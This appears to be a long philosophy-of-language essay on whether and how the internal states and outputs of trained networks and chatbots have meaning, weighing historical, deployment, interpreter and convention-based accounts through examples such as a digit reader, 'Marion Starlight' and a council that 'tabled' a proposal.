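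Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises another objection to the historical account. Cojocariu argues that theories of selected functions earned their credibility by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. The theories lose their force for systems that training selected for producing adequate language. A language model in training only has to match the words, so it faces no consequence like the hunger of a frog that confuses a fly with a shadow.

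The objection is stronger against language models than against the digit reader, whose training depended on what each picture showed, at least as people judged it. Cojocariu thinks that living organisms achieve a connection with the world through encounters that matter to them, and that a hospital's computer doesn't achieve one by being useful. But the objection matters less to anyone looking only for derived content, because a map can be about a river without having such encounters.

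### Trained for one thing and used for another

In most cases the two accounts agree, because people usually train a system for something close to what they use it for. They disagree when people use a system for something quite different from what it was trained for.

| Network | Content by selected function | Content by deployment function |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on digits and used to sort letters | P is about closed tops | P is about closed tops |
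| A chance duplicate of that network, used to sort letters | None at first | P is about closed tops |
| Trained on pictures in which every seven has a stain, used where there are no stains | One unit is about the stain | That unit has none |
| Trained to predict words, used by a hospital to answer questions about doses | One state is about the dose that texts usually give | That state is about the dose that patients should get |

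The second case is a version of Davidson's swamp case, in which lightning happens to create a duplicate of a person. Suppose a faulty disk fills with random numbers that happen to match all 25,450 numbers in the trained network, and someone finds that the result reads digits perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the swamp case to show that theories relying on evolutionary history alone have difficulty accounting for artificial systems. It reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that the duplicate would not have settled content straight away, but allows that functions can come from sources other than biological evolution, such as learning.

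Shea's approach covers an ordinary trained network because it has a history of learning, but the random disk has no such history. For Williams the history is irrelevant, and P has a function as soon as the post office starts using the disk. This is perhaps the more natural verdict, since a clerk who traced a misdirected letter to P would describe the fault the same way for either network.

The stain case favours the historical account. Suppose the scanner that produced the training pictures left a small stain in the corner of every seven, and one hidden unit came to respond to the stain because this was an easy way to recognise sevens. The post office's scanner is clean, so the unit does nothing there until a speck of dust lands in the same corner and the network reads a two as a seven. The obvious explanation is that the unit registers the stain and the network mistook the dust for it. But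 Williams's account gives the unit no content, because the unit contributes nothing to sorting letters and so has no deployment function.

He could reply that researchers can explain the mistake by its causes, including the unit's history, without saying that the unit represents anything. This is true, but it weakens his argument from usefulness, because researchers who want to predict failures are often interested in the very results of training that nobody wants.

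Williams has the advantage in the hospital case. Suppose doctors have recently halved the recommended dose of a drug, and most of the texts in the training data give the old one. A chatbot's internal state carries the old figure. Training may have kept the state because it helped to predict what people write about doses, and it is an accurate record of that, but it is dangerously wrong for the hospital. Williams can say that the state has the job of tracking the right dose, which is how it helps with most other drugs, and that here it fails. Defenders of selected functions could try to reach the same verdict by arguing that training favoured states that track medical facts, but they would need evidence about the training, and the hospital's purpose is much easier to establish.

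If a machine were put to a new use, its deployment functions would also change, even if nothing inside it did. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much we think an internal state's content should depend on its surroundings.

### Labels that researchers add afterwards

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain neural networks by uncovering the mechanisms inside them. A common method is to find the inputs that make a part of the network most active and label that part with a description of what the inputs have in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which Williams wrote with Søgaard and others, treats the prior question of how to divide a network into parts as an open problem. *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, the Pioneer Centre for AI's description of a Danish research programme, states that most technical approaches assume networks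 learn representations of features relevant to their task, but that there is no consensus on how to determine what these representations are about.

A label on a hidden unit might describe content the unit already had, or it might give the unit its content, as the table did for the output units. One way to tell is to ask whether the label could be wrong. The developers couldn't have been wrong when they paired J with "9", because the pairing was a decision. A label for P could be wrong, because predictions based on it may fail.

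Suppose a researcher collects 200 pictures and asks people which have a closed top. She compares two labels for P by checking how often each predicts whether P is high.

| Label | Pictures that fit the label | P high among these | P high among the others | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed top" | 80 | 76 | 12 of 120 | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| "Much ink near the top" | 92 | 86 | 2 of 108 | 192 of 200 (96%) |

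The second label does slightly better, but this is weak evidence because the two labels fit mostly the same pictures. She needs pictures that separate them, such as nines written with a very thin pen. If P is high for 17 out of 20 thin nines, "closed top" is right 17 times and "much ink" only three times. Williams makes a similar demand of claims about language models. In a 2026 article in *Mind and Language*, with an abstract on PhilPeople's page *Iwan Williams*, he argues that text-based models may well represent the real world, but that showing this requires carefully ruling out more modest contents. For example, a state that seems to be about grapefruits might only be about the word "grapefruit".

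Besides predicting when P is high, the researcher can test what P does by setting it to zero while the network processes the first picture and leaving everything else unchanged. With Q at 0.5, the score for nine falls from 3.5 to 0.5 and the score for four rises from −1.0 to 1.0, so the network now classifies the nine as a four. This is evidence that the network uses P to tell nines from fours.

If all the weights from P were zero, P would still be high for closed tops, and the label would predict its activity just as well, but P would have no effect on the rest of the network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* holds that content depends on what a system is set up to do with a state as well as on what produces it. An idle P would carry information about closed tops the way smoke carries information about fire. It would have no function on Williams's account, and probably none on the historical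 one, because nothing in training would have favored keeping it.

So far the researcher seems to be discovering something. Both accounts of function support this, because P had its function before she studied it, whether that function came from training or from the post office. On Hurshman's view, however, her work supplies the kind of belief that the engineers lacked.

But researchers also use their labels. Suppose the post office connects P to a warning light marked "closed top" so that a clerk can check doubtful fours and nines by eye. The light has derived content, like a thermometer reading, because people installed it to stand for something. Because of the label, P now has a second job, which is to control the light correctly.

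Finding out what P is about can be hard to separate from deciding what it should be about. Suppose that in all twelve of the open-topped pictures for which P was high, the top nearly closes, with a gap of only a pixel or two. The researcher might conclude that P is about tops that are closed or almost closed, and change the label. She would then have learned what P was about. Or she might keep the label, count the twelve pictures as errors and retrain the network until P is low for them. She would then have decided what P should be about, as the programmer on the first team did before she wrote any code.

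## Users who write prompts and readers who interpret outputs

A chatbot's user can often decide what a word will stand for by typing a definition. She can't retrain the network, which is what a researcher has to do to make a hidden unit stand for closed tops.

Suppose Mina, who runs a bakery, types "I call my older oven Bertha. Write a notice telling the staff that Bertha won't be ready until Friday." The chatbot prints "Bertha is out of use until Friday." Neither the developers nor the people who wrote the training text had heard of this oven. The name stands for the oven because of Mina, who easily passes the four tests. She meant one particular oven, the name is in the notice because she typed it, and the notice will be false if an engineer repairs the oven on Wednesday.

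Giving a new meaning to an old word is less reliable. Suppose Mina adds that "morning" will mean the hours before the shop opens at seven, and the chatbot later prints "The flour arrives in the morning, at about ten." The sentence contradicts itself by her definition, but readers would give "morning" its ordinary meaning. Her intention was clear and specific, but it didn't influence this output, so it fails the link test. She could check this by changing the definition. If the chatbot prints the same sentence however she defines "morning", her definition doesn't give the word its meaning.

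A user can also help to name somebody she hasn't identified. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the user in the guessing game that produced "Marion Starlight" might intend the new name to stand for whoever the surrounding text best describes. In the picture task, "Velp" would stand for whichever part of the drawing best fits the text. This would be a fairly ordinary case of naming by description, except that a machine supplies both the name and the description.

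But it matters exactly what the user intended. If she meant whoever best fits the description, we have to count the matching facts. In the text, Starlight is credited with a famous pamphlet against the monarchy. Robespierre isn't mainly known for anything of the kind, whereas Saint-Just published a long poem mocking the monarchy in 1789, so a strict count might favour him. Most people playing a guessing game would instead mean whoever the other player has picked. In that case the facts are only clues, and the name has a bearer only if something in the model's workings amounts to picking Robespierre, which the user's intention can't bring about.

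### Standing instructions from a deployer

A deployer can settle some meanings before anyone uses the system. For example, a ferry company in British Columbia might tell its chatbot that prices are in Canadian dollars and that "the island" means Vancouver Island. A customer then asks about fares, and the chatbot prints "A return ticket to the island costs $40." Nobody at the company foresaw this sentence, but their general intention covers it, much as the thermometer maker's covers 21.38472 degrees, so the sentence is false if the fare is 45 Canadian dollars.

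English leaves the choice of island and dollar to context, so the company can fill these gaps. It has much less control over the meaning of a word like "free". Suppose a delivery firm instructs its chatbot to use "free" for anything that costs nothing in the first month. A customer who reads "Delivery is free", signs up and gets a bill in the second month can rightly complain that the sentence was false.

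The firm had a specific intention, and its instruction caused the output, but she had no way of knowing about it. So passing the four tests may not be enough to change a word's shared meaning. Readers also need some way to find out about the change. Contracts meet this need by including their special definitions where both parties can read them.

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, proposes something similar for chatbots in law, education and public debate. A "context header" could state the sources, jurisdiction and institutional values that an answer assumes. For example, a housing chatbot might display "These answers concern the law of England". A tenant in Scotland who read "You must give one month's notice" would then know that the sentence wasn't about her. The proposal is conceptual, and Razeghi reports no experiments on whether readers would notice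 such headers. But a visible header would help in the delivery firm's case, where customers couldn't see the instruction that was supposed to change the meaning.

### A prompt that nobody wrote

Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the user's intention makes "Marion Starlight" stand for Robespierre. They imagine feeding a model random prompts, perhaps from a program that picks single words by chance, without any intentions about the text that results. By luck, one prompt exactly matches their own request for a disguised historical figure, and the model replies with the same story about Starlight. It seems to them that the name would still stand for Robespierre, although no user's intention could explain this.

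If the request had 50 words and the program had a one in a thousand chance of picking each at the right moment, only one prompt in 10<sup>150</sup> would match it. The thought experiment is still legitimate, but our reactions to such an unlikely case may not be very reliable, and Lederman and Mahowald report only their own reactions.

Developers often use one model to write thousands of test questions for another. Suppose the second model answers one of them with "Austen wrote *Emma*", and no person has written or read the question. The answer seems just as true as it would if a pupil had asked. Whoever set up the test intended to run it, but that intention doesn't determine what "Austen" stands for.

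If the sentence keeps its meaning without a user, something else must be enough to give it that meaning, and this would presumably also be present in the pupil's conversation. This is a good argument against treating the user as the source of meaning for ordinary words, but the user may still be the source in other cases. Suppose the random prompt happens to match Mina's, and the model prints "Bertha is out of use until Friday." Because there is no Mina and no oven, the name "Bertha" stands for nothing.

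The name "Marion Starlight" is harder to judge because its description doesn't mention the user. Lederman and Mahowald's reaction may also have a different explanation. Anyone who considers their example has read the story about Starlight and been told that it fits Robespierre. If readers can determine whom a name refers to, we may feel that "Marion Starlight" refers to him because we are imagining ourselves as its readers. The feeling is perhaps weaker if we instead imagine that the reply is deleted before anyone sees it.

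### Sending what a chatbot has drafted

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord, and it drafts "I have had no hot water since Monday." While the draft is on her screen, she hasn't told the landlord anything. Once she signs and sends it, she has made that claim, and if she knows it is false, she has lied. The words haven't changed, but she now means something by them, so the text has a speaker meaning it may have lacked before.

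People adopted other people's words in this way long before chatbots, for example when they signed printed birthday cards. Razeghi makes the related point that a language model's outputs are proposals that "become action-guiding only through human appropriation", meaning that a person has to interpret an output and put it to use. But a draft must already have a literal meaning before anyone adopts it, because the tenant has to understand it to decide whether to send it.

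A user who adopts a draft can settle some things it leaves open. When the tenant signs the letter, "I" clearly stands for her. If she knows two people called Sam and the letter begins "Dear Sam", the name stands for the one she is writing to.

But she can't choose what the other words mean. Suppose her landlord reads only German, which she doesn't, and she asks the chatbot for a German version of a letter saying that the hot water stopped on Monday. If the chatbot writes "Mittwoch" (Wednesday) instead, the sentence she sends means that the hot water stopped on Wednesday, even though she meant Monday. Her landlord reads the letter correctly if he takes it to mean Wednesday.

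People also adopt text they have barely read, which can make them responsible for sentences they never meant. If the tenant didn't notice that the draft ended with a threat to withhold the rent, she probably didn't mean to threaten anyone. Her landlord could still reasonably hold her to it, because she signed the letter.

People could also give "Marion Starlight" a bearer by adopting the name. If a history teacher used it for Robespierre in a quiz, it would stand for him in her lessons because she intends it to. It is less clear whether this could affect what the name meant in the original output. Lederman and Mahowald list several philosophers whose work might help explain how a name could enter a language without anyone's intention. One is Henry Jackman, who has argued that later uses of a word can help determine what it meant earlier. On a view like his, the teacher's choice might determine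 who Starlight was in the original output. But another teacher might use the name for Saint-Just, and nothing in the original text would make either of them wrong.

Sometimes a reader wants to adopt a word without knowing exactly what it stands for. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It finds a factor that matches no human word. People could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think this is too easy, because the word lets people say only what they could already say by pointing to the light.

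People might instead want "gloobish" to stand for the feature itself, and rely on the system only to determine which feature that is. If an engineer later rewired the light to flash for something else, the word would still stand for the original feature. Here the reader's intention and the system's behaviour would both contribute to the meaning. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can rely on a system in this way, since deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and a system may not know anything.

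### What readers can come to know

Readers might give a text its meaning even when nobody adopts it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising option for anyone who holds that "Marion Starlight" refers but denies that models have intentions. The simplest version, on which a text means whatever its readers would take it to mean, wrongly implies that the wind's grooves are about Shakespeare too, since they look exactly like the woman's writing.

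Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, make a more sophisticated proposal about what interpreters can come to know. They separate three kinds of fact. The first kind is about meaning, such as the fact that "Aristotle" stands for Aristotle. The second kind explains the first. On a theory such as Kripke's, the name stands for Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. The third kind would explain why a chain of uses matters, rather than, for example, the descriptions that speakers have in mind. Cappelen and Dever think we need a principle for choosing between such theories.

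They adapt their principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex thinks he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and comes to believe that she is kind, brave and honest (Williamson uses letters for these qualities), and that she is in front of him. Bea has none of these qualities, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, happens to have all three.

Suppose Alex sees Bea in front of him and forms three beliefs about her character from her face. Those three beliefs happen to be true of Ceres, who is somewhere else. If we interpret Alex in the way that makes most of his beliefs true, "she" stands for Ceres, because that gives him three true beliefs and only one false one, that she is in front of him. This is absurd, since he is obviously thinking about Bea. Williamson suggests maximising Alex's knowledge instead. If "she" stands for Ceres, Alex knows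 none of the four things, because faces don't reveal character and he is right only by luck. If "she" stands for Bea, he knows that she is in front of him. Williamson thinks this also explains why causal links matter to reference, since people usually gain knowledge through them.

Cappelen and Dever propose that the best theory of a system's content is the one that maximises the knowledge of the people who interpret it. They reason that people attribute content to AI systems mainly to learn things, so our knowledge matters rather than the system's. They don't try to defend this in full, and they accept that someone with other interests might prefer another principle.

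The principle is a way to choose a general theory, which then applies to every output, including the false ones. It does not justify reading each output in whatever way is most useful. Suppose a chatbot prints "The last train leaves at 11:40", but the last train actually leaves at 11:10. A reader could make the sentence true by deciding that "11:40" means ten past eleven, but only if she already knew when the train left, so she would learn nothing. If she uses a theory on which "11:40" always means twenty to twelve, she can learn the times of all the trains that the chatbot gets right.

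The principle also gives us no reason to treat the wind's grooves as meaningful. The wind could as easily have left 1654 as 1564, so a reader who believed the date because of the grooves would be right by luck. Lederman and Mahowald assume that Cappelen and Dever would exclude the grooves for this reason. But this shows only that readers gain no knowledge by counting the grooves as a sentence, not that they would lose any if they did so without relying on the grooves.

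### The frog that croaks before rain

Lederman and Mahowald give a harder example for the principle. Suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak happens to sound like the English word "rain". An English speaker who heard it could come to know that it would rain the next day. The principle therefore appears to imply that the croak has linguistic meaning, but intuitively it has none.

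A defender could reply that the resemblance to English contributes nothing to this knowledge. Someone who noticed the pattern would learn just as much if the croak sounded like "quonk", the way people learn about fires from smoke. A newcomer who hears "rain" and packs an umbrella is lucky that the croak happens to sound like the right word, since she would have got wet if the same croak had sounded like "dry".

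When a chatbot looks up the forecast and prints "Rain tomorrow", its readers rely on their knowledge of English to learn about the weather. They would learn nothing if it printed "Quonk tomorrow". The choice of "rain" over "dry" is also no coincidence, since the model learned the word from people who used it for rain.

This distinguishes the chatbot from the frog, but it adds to the principle a requirement that the knowledge come through the conventions of English and a link to people who follow them. With this requirement, readers' knowledge no longer explains the meaning by itself. Perhaps Cappelen and Dever could argue that the theories that give readers the most knowledge would include the requirement anyway. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that meeting the challenge would take more work, not that it is impossible.

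The croak might still have non-linguistic content. If the frog's ancestors survived because other frogs heard the croak and moved to higher ground, a theory of selected function could treat it as a signal about rain. The croak would have that content whether or not an English speaker was listening.

### One program for chess and war

In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined one program that simulates a war and another that simulates a game of chess. By an unlikely accident, they become identical when translated into the code that the computer runs. Dennett (1991) wrote in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* that Fodor's paper was aimed at AI in general and at procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics explains a word's meaning by the procedures a computer carries out with it. If the procedures are the same for chess and for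 war, they can't explain why one program is about knights and the other about tanks.

Suppose a program stores the column and row of each of several items on a grid, and its memory changes as follows.

| Change in memory | As chess | As war |
|---|---|---|
| Item 4 goes from column 3, row 2 to column 3, row 6 | White's rook moves up the board | A tank unit advances north |
| The program deletes item 9, which was at column 3, row 6 | White captures Black's knight | The defenders lose a gun position |
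| A stored value changes from 0 to 1 | It is Black's turn | The defenders can now respond |

Both readings fit everything the program does. Finding a reading that fits is an achievement, as Haugeland's machine showed, but other readings may fit equally well. *Interpretational Semantics*, by the philosopher Robert Cummins, describes an adding machine in terms of how we interpret it. The machine adds if, when someone presses keys we interpret as two numbers, it displays something we interpret as their sum.

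But the same machine also multiplies if we take each numeral *n* to stand for 2<sup>n</sup>. When someone presses 3 + 4 and the display shows 7, this now means 8 × 16 = 128. This always works, because 2<sup>n</sup> × 2<sup>m</sup> = 2<sup>n+m</sup>. No test of the machine could show that it really adds rather than multiplies. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, asks more generally whether we can fully describe an algorithm without mentioning a purpose in the outside world.

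Suppose two people use the toy program at once. A player sees a chessboard on his screen, and an officer sees a map of a real battle on hers, which her staff update from radio reports. It seems reasonable to say the number for row 6 is about a square on the board in his use and about a stretch of land in hers. If the tanks have stopped at row 5, the officer's map is wrong, but there is nothing wrong with the chess game. So one internal state can have two derived contents, each with its own standard of error.

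Still, the content doesn't change whenever someone new looks at it. If the chess player glanced at the officer's screen and took it for an unusual chess display, he would be mistaken about what it showed. The two contents come from two established uses, which have different displays, sources of information and consequences, and a passing reader's interpretation doesn't create a third.

The words in a chatbot's reply are less flexible in meaning than numbers in memory because they already have a use. In a later paper, Cappelen and Dever warn against relying on this too quickly. They argue that a system's output could look like English without having English content, because the system might be using our words to express something else. They suggest that what GPT-3, an early large language model, means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its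 training, extracts and stores text.

Cappelen and Dever present this as a possibility but don't argue for it, and their own earlier principle seems to count against it. If "The next train leaves at 9:40" meant something about web archives, readers would learn nothing from it about trains or archives, whereas they learn a good deal by reading it as English. The suggestion may matter more for a system's own content, if it has any, than for the content its outputs derive from people.

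### A council in Leeds and a reader in Boston

Even readers who agree that a sentence is in English may speak different dialects. Suppose Ben, who lives in Leeds, asks a chatbot what the city council has done about a new tram line. The chatbot prints "The council tabled the proposal on Monday." Tabling a proposal means putting it forward for discussion in British English, but postponing discussion of it in American English. Ben forwards the sentence to Alice in Boston, who concludes that the tram line is on hold.

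Ben's question, spelling and topic are all British, and they influence the words the model prints. This is a good reason to say that the sentence has its British meaning and that Alice has misread it. If Ben explained, she would probably agree rather than insist that the sentence was correct in Leeds but meant something else in Boston.

If the chatbot had printed only "They tabled it" in reply to a question that gave no clue about the country, the meaning of "tabled" might be indeterminate, like the amount in "a billion pounds". But even then the meaning wouldn't vary with the reader. The sentence wouldn't settle what happened, so Ben and Alice would both be wrong to feel sure.

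Readers can also understand a sentence in the same way but use it differently. Suppose a chatbot prints "The river is three feet deep at the ford." A mother with a small child concludes that she can't cross there, and a canoeist concludes that he can paddle through. The sentence is relevant to them for opposite reasons, but it gives both the same depth. If the river is one foot deep there, the sentence has misled them both.

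Some words stand for different things depending on who reads them. The "you" on a "Jesus loves you" billboard stands for each passer-by in turn. This is because of a rule of English about words on billboards, not because the passer-by decides it. In a chat, "you" normally stands for the person who typed the question. If a chatbot asks a user about her weight and then tells her "You can take two tablets", her young son would be making a dangerous mistake if he read this and took two himself.

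People can communicate without having exactly the same thing in mind. Cappelen and Dever mention the view that the listener only needs to take up a content similar to the speaker's. The philosopher Gottlob Frege, for example, doubted that two people ever attach exactly the same sense to a name, but thought they could communicate if their senses were close. A tram engineer and a schoolchild will associate different things with "tram", but both can learn from the chatbot's reply that the council has discussed a tram line. Alice's error is of a different kind, because she ends up with the opposite idea of what the council did.

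Literal meaning still depends on readers as a group because, as Cappelen and Dever point out, the facts that determine meaning depend on how a community behaves. Names refer to their original bearers partly because speakers care about a name's history and let experts correct them. In a community that did neither, names might work differently. If everyone in Britain gradually adopted the American use of "table", a British chatbot's sentences would take on the American meaning. But Alice can't change the meaning by reading one message in her own way.

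Lederman and Mahowald's notion of intelligibility also doesn't depend on any particular reader, because it requires only that someone could understand the words. So a chatbot's explanation of inflation is still intelligible if a child can't follow it, and it doesn't gain a second meaning if a reader finds a secret message in it.

### Misreading

Someone could instead hold that a text has no meaning apart from what each reader makes of it. This view easily explains why "Marion Starlight" can stand for Robespierre for one reader and Saint-Just for another. But it implies that Alice didn't misread the sentence about the tram line and only read it differently from Ben. If she then cancelled a trip to a public meeting because she thought the discussion was off, on this view we couldn't say that she had misunderstood the message, only that her plans had turned out badly.

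Disagreement would also become hard to explain. Suppose two pupils argue about whether a chatbot's sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1654" is right. If the sentence means something different to each of them, one can call it true and the other false without contradicting each other. Readers would also struggle to learn anything from a text, because they would find in it only the meaning they had given it. So although Cappelen and Dever's proposal gives interpreters a central role, it would make little sense if each interpreter could choose the content.

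Cappelen and Dever also argue that content can't come from just anything. They imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is telling him it's snowing because the rock has quartz crystals in a certain place. When a friend objects that rocks have no beliefs, intentions or conventions, he answers that rocks acquire content in their own way. Cappelen and Dever reply that if content is about the conditions in which something is true, whatever gives the rock its content must help to explain the difference between snow and no snow. The crystals stay in the same place whatever the weather. The owner could decide to use the rock as a sign by putting it on the windowsill whenever it snows. His family could then learn about the weather from it, and he could make mistakes, such as putting it there when it isn't snowing.

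Readers can also understand an output correctly and still misjudge how much weight it carries. Razeghi calls this "interpretive misplacement", in which readers take a fluent output for a settled reading even though it omits its sources, its assumptions and other defensible readings. For example, suppose a lease requires the tenant to keep the garden "in good order", and a chatbot prints "This means you have to replace the broken fence." A tenant who takes this to be about the fence and her obligations has understood the sentence. But if courts have often read such clauses more narrowly, she is wrong to assume it settles what her lease requires, and she may pay for a fence she didn't have to replace.

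## Whether the conventions of a language are enough without anyone's intention

A chatbot's sentence about Austen seems to keep its meaning even when no person asked for it. Perhaps English alone gives the sentence that meaning, whatever printed it. But many philosophers of language think a sentence means something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions. As Stone and Stojnić point out, this leaves three claims that can't all be true:

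- The sentences chatbots print are meaningful.
- A sentence is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

A communicative intention, as the philosopher Paul Grice understood it, is more than a wish to affect people. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* illustrates the idea with a woman who shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre. The woman wants the audience to believe that there is a fire, to recognise that she wants them to believe it, and to believe it partly because they recognise this. If a nervous tic made her shout the word, the audience might still run, but by Grice's standard she wouldn't have meant anything.

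Current chatbots don't seem to have intentions like this. Stone and Stojnić note that training rewards a chatbot for texts that score well, and the best-scoring texts need not convey the same claim. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast a language model with Sita, who tells somebody in New York which subway train to take. She remembers the route and chooses among wordings that all express it. The model picks each next word partly at random, and different picks can lead to contradictory answers.

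Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbots' sentences are meaningful. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, seem to reject it too. Cappelen and Dever argue instead, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what communicative intentions ChatGPT could have, given what engineers know about how it works.

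Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement that the producer must have such intentions. Someone who thinks a chatbot's words are like a photocopy also rejects it, because on that view the words get their meaning from the biographer's intention, not the machine's. Stone and Stojnić go further and argue that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if no individual intended it to.

### Bats, glasses and a tall five-year-old

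Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous sentences to defend the requirement for a speaker's intention. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita sees a dark shape, takes it for the animal and says this. Everyone else can see a cricket bat in the window, so they think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her word "bat" stands for what she intended, even though all her listeners understood it differently.

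Pronouns raise the same problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Even if each pronoun must refer to one of the two women, the second sentence has four readings, and a little background can make any of them natural.

| "She" | "her" | Who was wearing whose glasses | Background that suits the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Maya | Maya was wearing her own | Sita recognised Maya by her glasses |
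| Sita | Sita | Sita was wearing her own | Sita can't see far without them |
| Maya | Sita | Maya was wearing Sita's | Sita had been looking for them all day |
| Sita | Maya | Sita was wearing Maya's | Sita had borrowed them that morning |

Words such as "tall" also leave the comparison group open. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-old boys, whose average height Hattiangadi and Schoubye put at 102 to 109 centimetres, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

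They argue that in each case the speaker's intention determines what the sentence says. If a language model without intentions printed the sentences about Sita and Maya, there would be no fact about which reading was correct. They conclude that the output would be meaningless.

This conclusion seems too strong for the example. On all four readings, one of the two women was wearing red glasses, so the text is false if neither was. A text can therefore rule things out even when nothing settles which of four readings is correct. The example supports the more modest view that some outputs are indeterminate, as "a billion pounds" was when nothing showed which usage the writer was following.

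### From some sentences to every sentence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even sentences with no pronouns or obviously ambiguous words, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", need intentions to give them meaning. Marks on a screen have no meaning of their own, and infinitely many possible languages could give the same marks different meanings. Conventions link marks to meanings, but they are arbitrary. They change over time, as with "awful", and differ between places. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about the luggage space of a car in British English.

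They argue that the speaker's intention determines which conventions she is following. Every sentence is like the one about the boot, because any string of marks belongs to many possible languages. Without an intention to connect it with one set of conventions, a string would have no meaning.

They don't think a speaker can mean whatever she likes. Sita can't use "boot" for the trunk of a car when she talks to Canadians, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. They also don't require her to think consciously about conventions. When she says "bat", her intention to talk about the animal can simply consist in a thought about the animal having led her to say the word.

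They are right that the marks alone don't determine a language, but something other than an intention could, as Ben's British question did for "tabled". If a British driver asks a chatbot about a rattle in her car and the chatbot prints "There may be something loose in the boot", the output is connected to the British convention because British people have written about cars this way.

It is even easier to tell which language "Madrid is the capital of Spain" belongs to, because the imaginary languages in which "Madrid" means something else have no speakers and so had no influence on the model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that most effects don't represent their causes. That is true, but here the causal history only has to show which language the words belong to, and the conventions of that language then determine what the words mean.

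Stone and Stojnić offer a similar account of words that look alike. "Racket" in the tennis sense goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began as an imitation of noise. They argue that which word a person uses depends on which entry she selects in her mental vocabulary. This selection is automatic and sometimes goes wrong, as when someone says "tennis bat".

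Something comparable happens in a language model. During training, the vectors for "racket" when it appears near words such as "serve" and "fault" move in one direction, and those for "racket" near "din" and "banging" in another, because this improves the model's predictions. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish word senses this way. So the single vector that Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to "bat" is only a starting point, as was the one for "Muhammad".

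This account can also explain Sita's mistake about the window. Her sentence was about the animal because she selected the word for the animal, and everyone can agree that the sentence was false. But her meaning is less public on this account than Stone and Stojnić suggest, because her listeners couldn't observe which word she had selected, and they all guessed wrong.

### Whether the user's question can settle the answer

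Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a user who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly. It prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Every reader would take "bat" to mean the animal, not a cricket bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what the word stands for here, because the model had no intention.

But they are more lenient about "quite tall". They write that the content of a model's output is indeterminate, "assuming that it is not piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". Suppose the mother of five-year-old Malik asks whether he is tall for his age, and the chatbot prints "Malik is quite tall." Her question supplies the comparison with other five-year-olds. If a question can do that, it's hard to see why a question about mammals can't settle what "bat" means.

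The exception also fits badly with their general argument. If nothing the model prints has a meaning, then "Malik" doesn't refer to anyone, and there is no claim for the mother's question to complete. The exception makes more sense if the words already have their English meanings and only the comparison is missing.

A user's question doesn't always settle what an ambiguous sentence means. If a user asks only for a short story, and the chatbot includes the sentences about Sita and Maya, the request doesn't show who was wearing the glasses, but the next sentence of the story might. For example, "Without them she couldn't tell a friend from a lamp post" would make it clear that Sita had them on.

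Stone and Stojnić think rules of English determine much of what people's words mean, even in human conversation. One of their examples, from the linguist Andrew Kehler, is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If listeners looked for the person the speaker probably had in mind, they would easily settle on Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that when a sentence draws a parallel like this, a rule links the pronoun to the person in the matching position.

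Rules like this don't remove every ambiguity. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. The rules determine who "him" is only once something else makes clear how the two halves are related. In a chatbot's story, the surrounding text often does this, and where it doesn't, the sentence stays ambiguous.

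### Learning from a pretence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, have to explain why people learn so much from them. They answer that readers give the outputs "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced them. Someone who found an ant's trail in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window" might do the same, though she would readily agree that the trail itself means nothing.

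The pretence can be useful. A reader who takes "bat" in the answer about flying mammals to mean the animal learns something true, whereas the sporting interpretation would make the answer obviously false. So she should choose the interpretation that is likely to teach her the most, although on their view no interpretation is correct. Consistent with this, they credit ChatGPT for the figure they give for the average height of five-year-old boys.

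But the pretence works much better with chatbots than with ants. Someone who pretended that the ant's trail was in English would have no reason to look for a bat in any window. The answer about mammals is informative because people who knew about bats wrote about them, using "bat" in its English sense, and the model's output depends on what they wrote. The pretence therefore works because of the same connection that other philosophers think gives the output its meaning.

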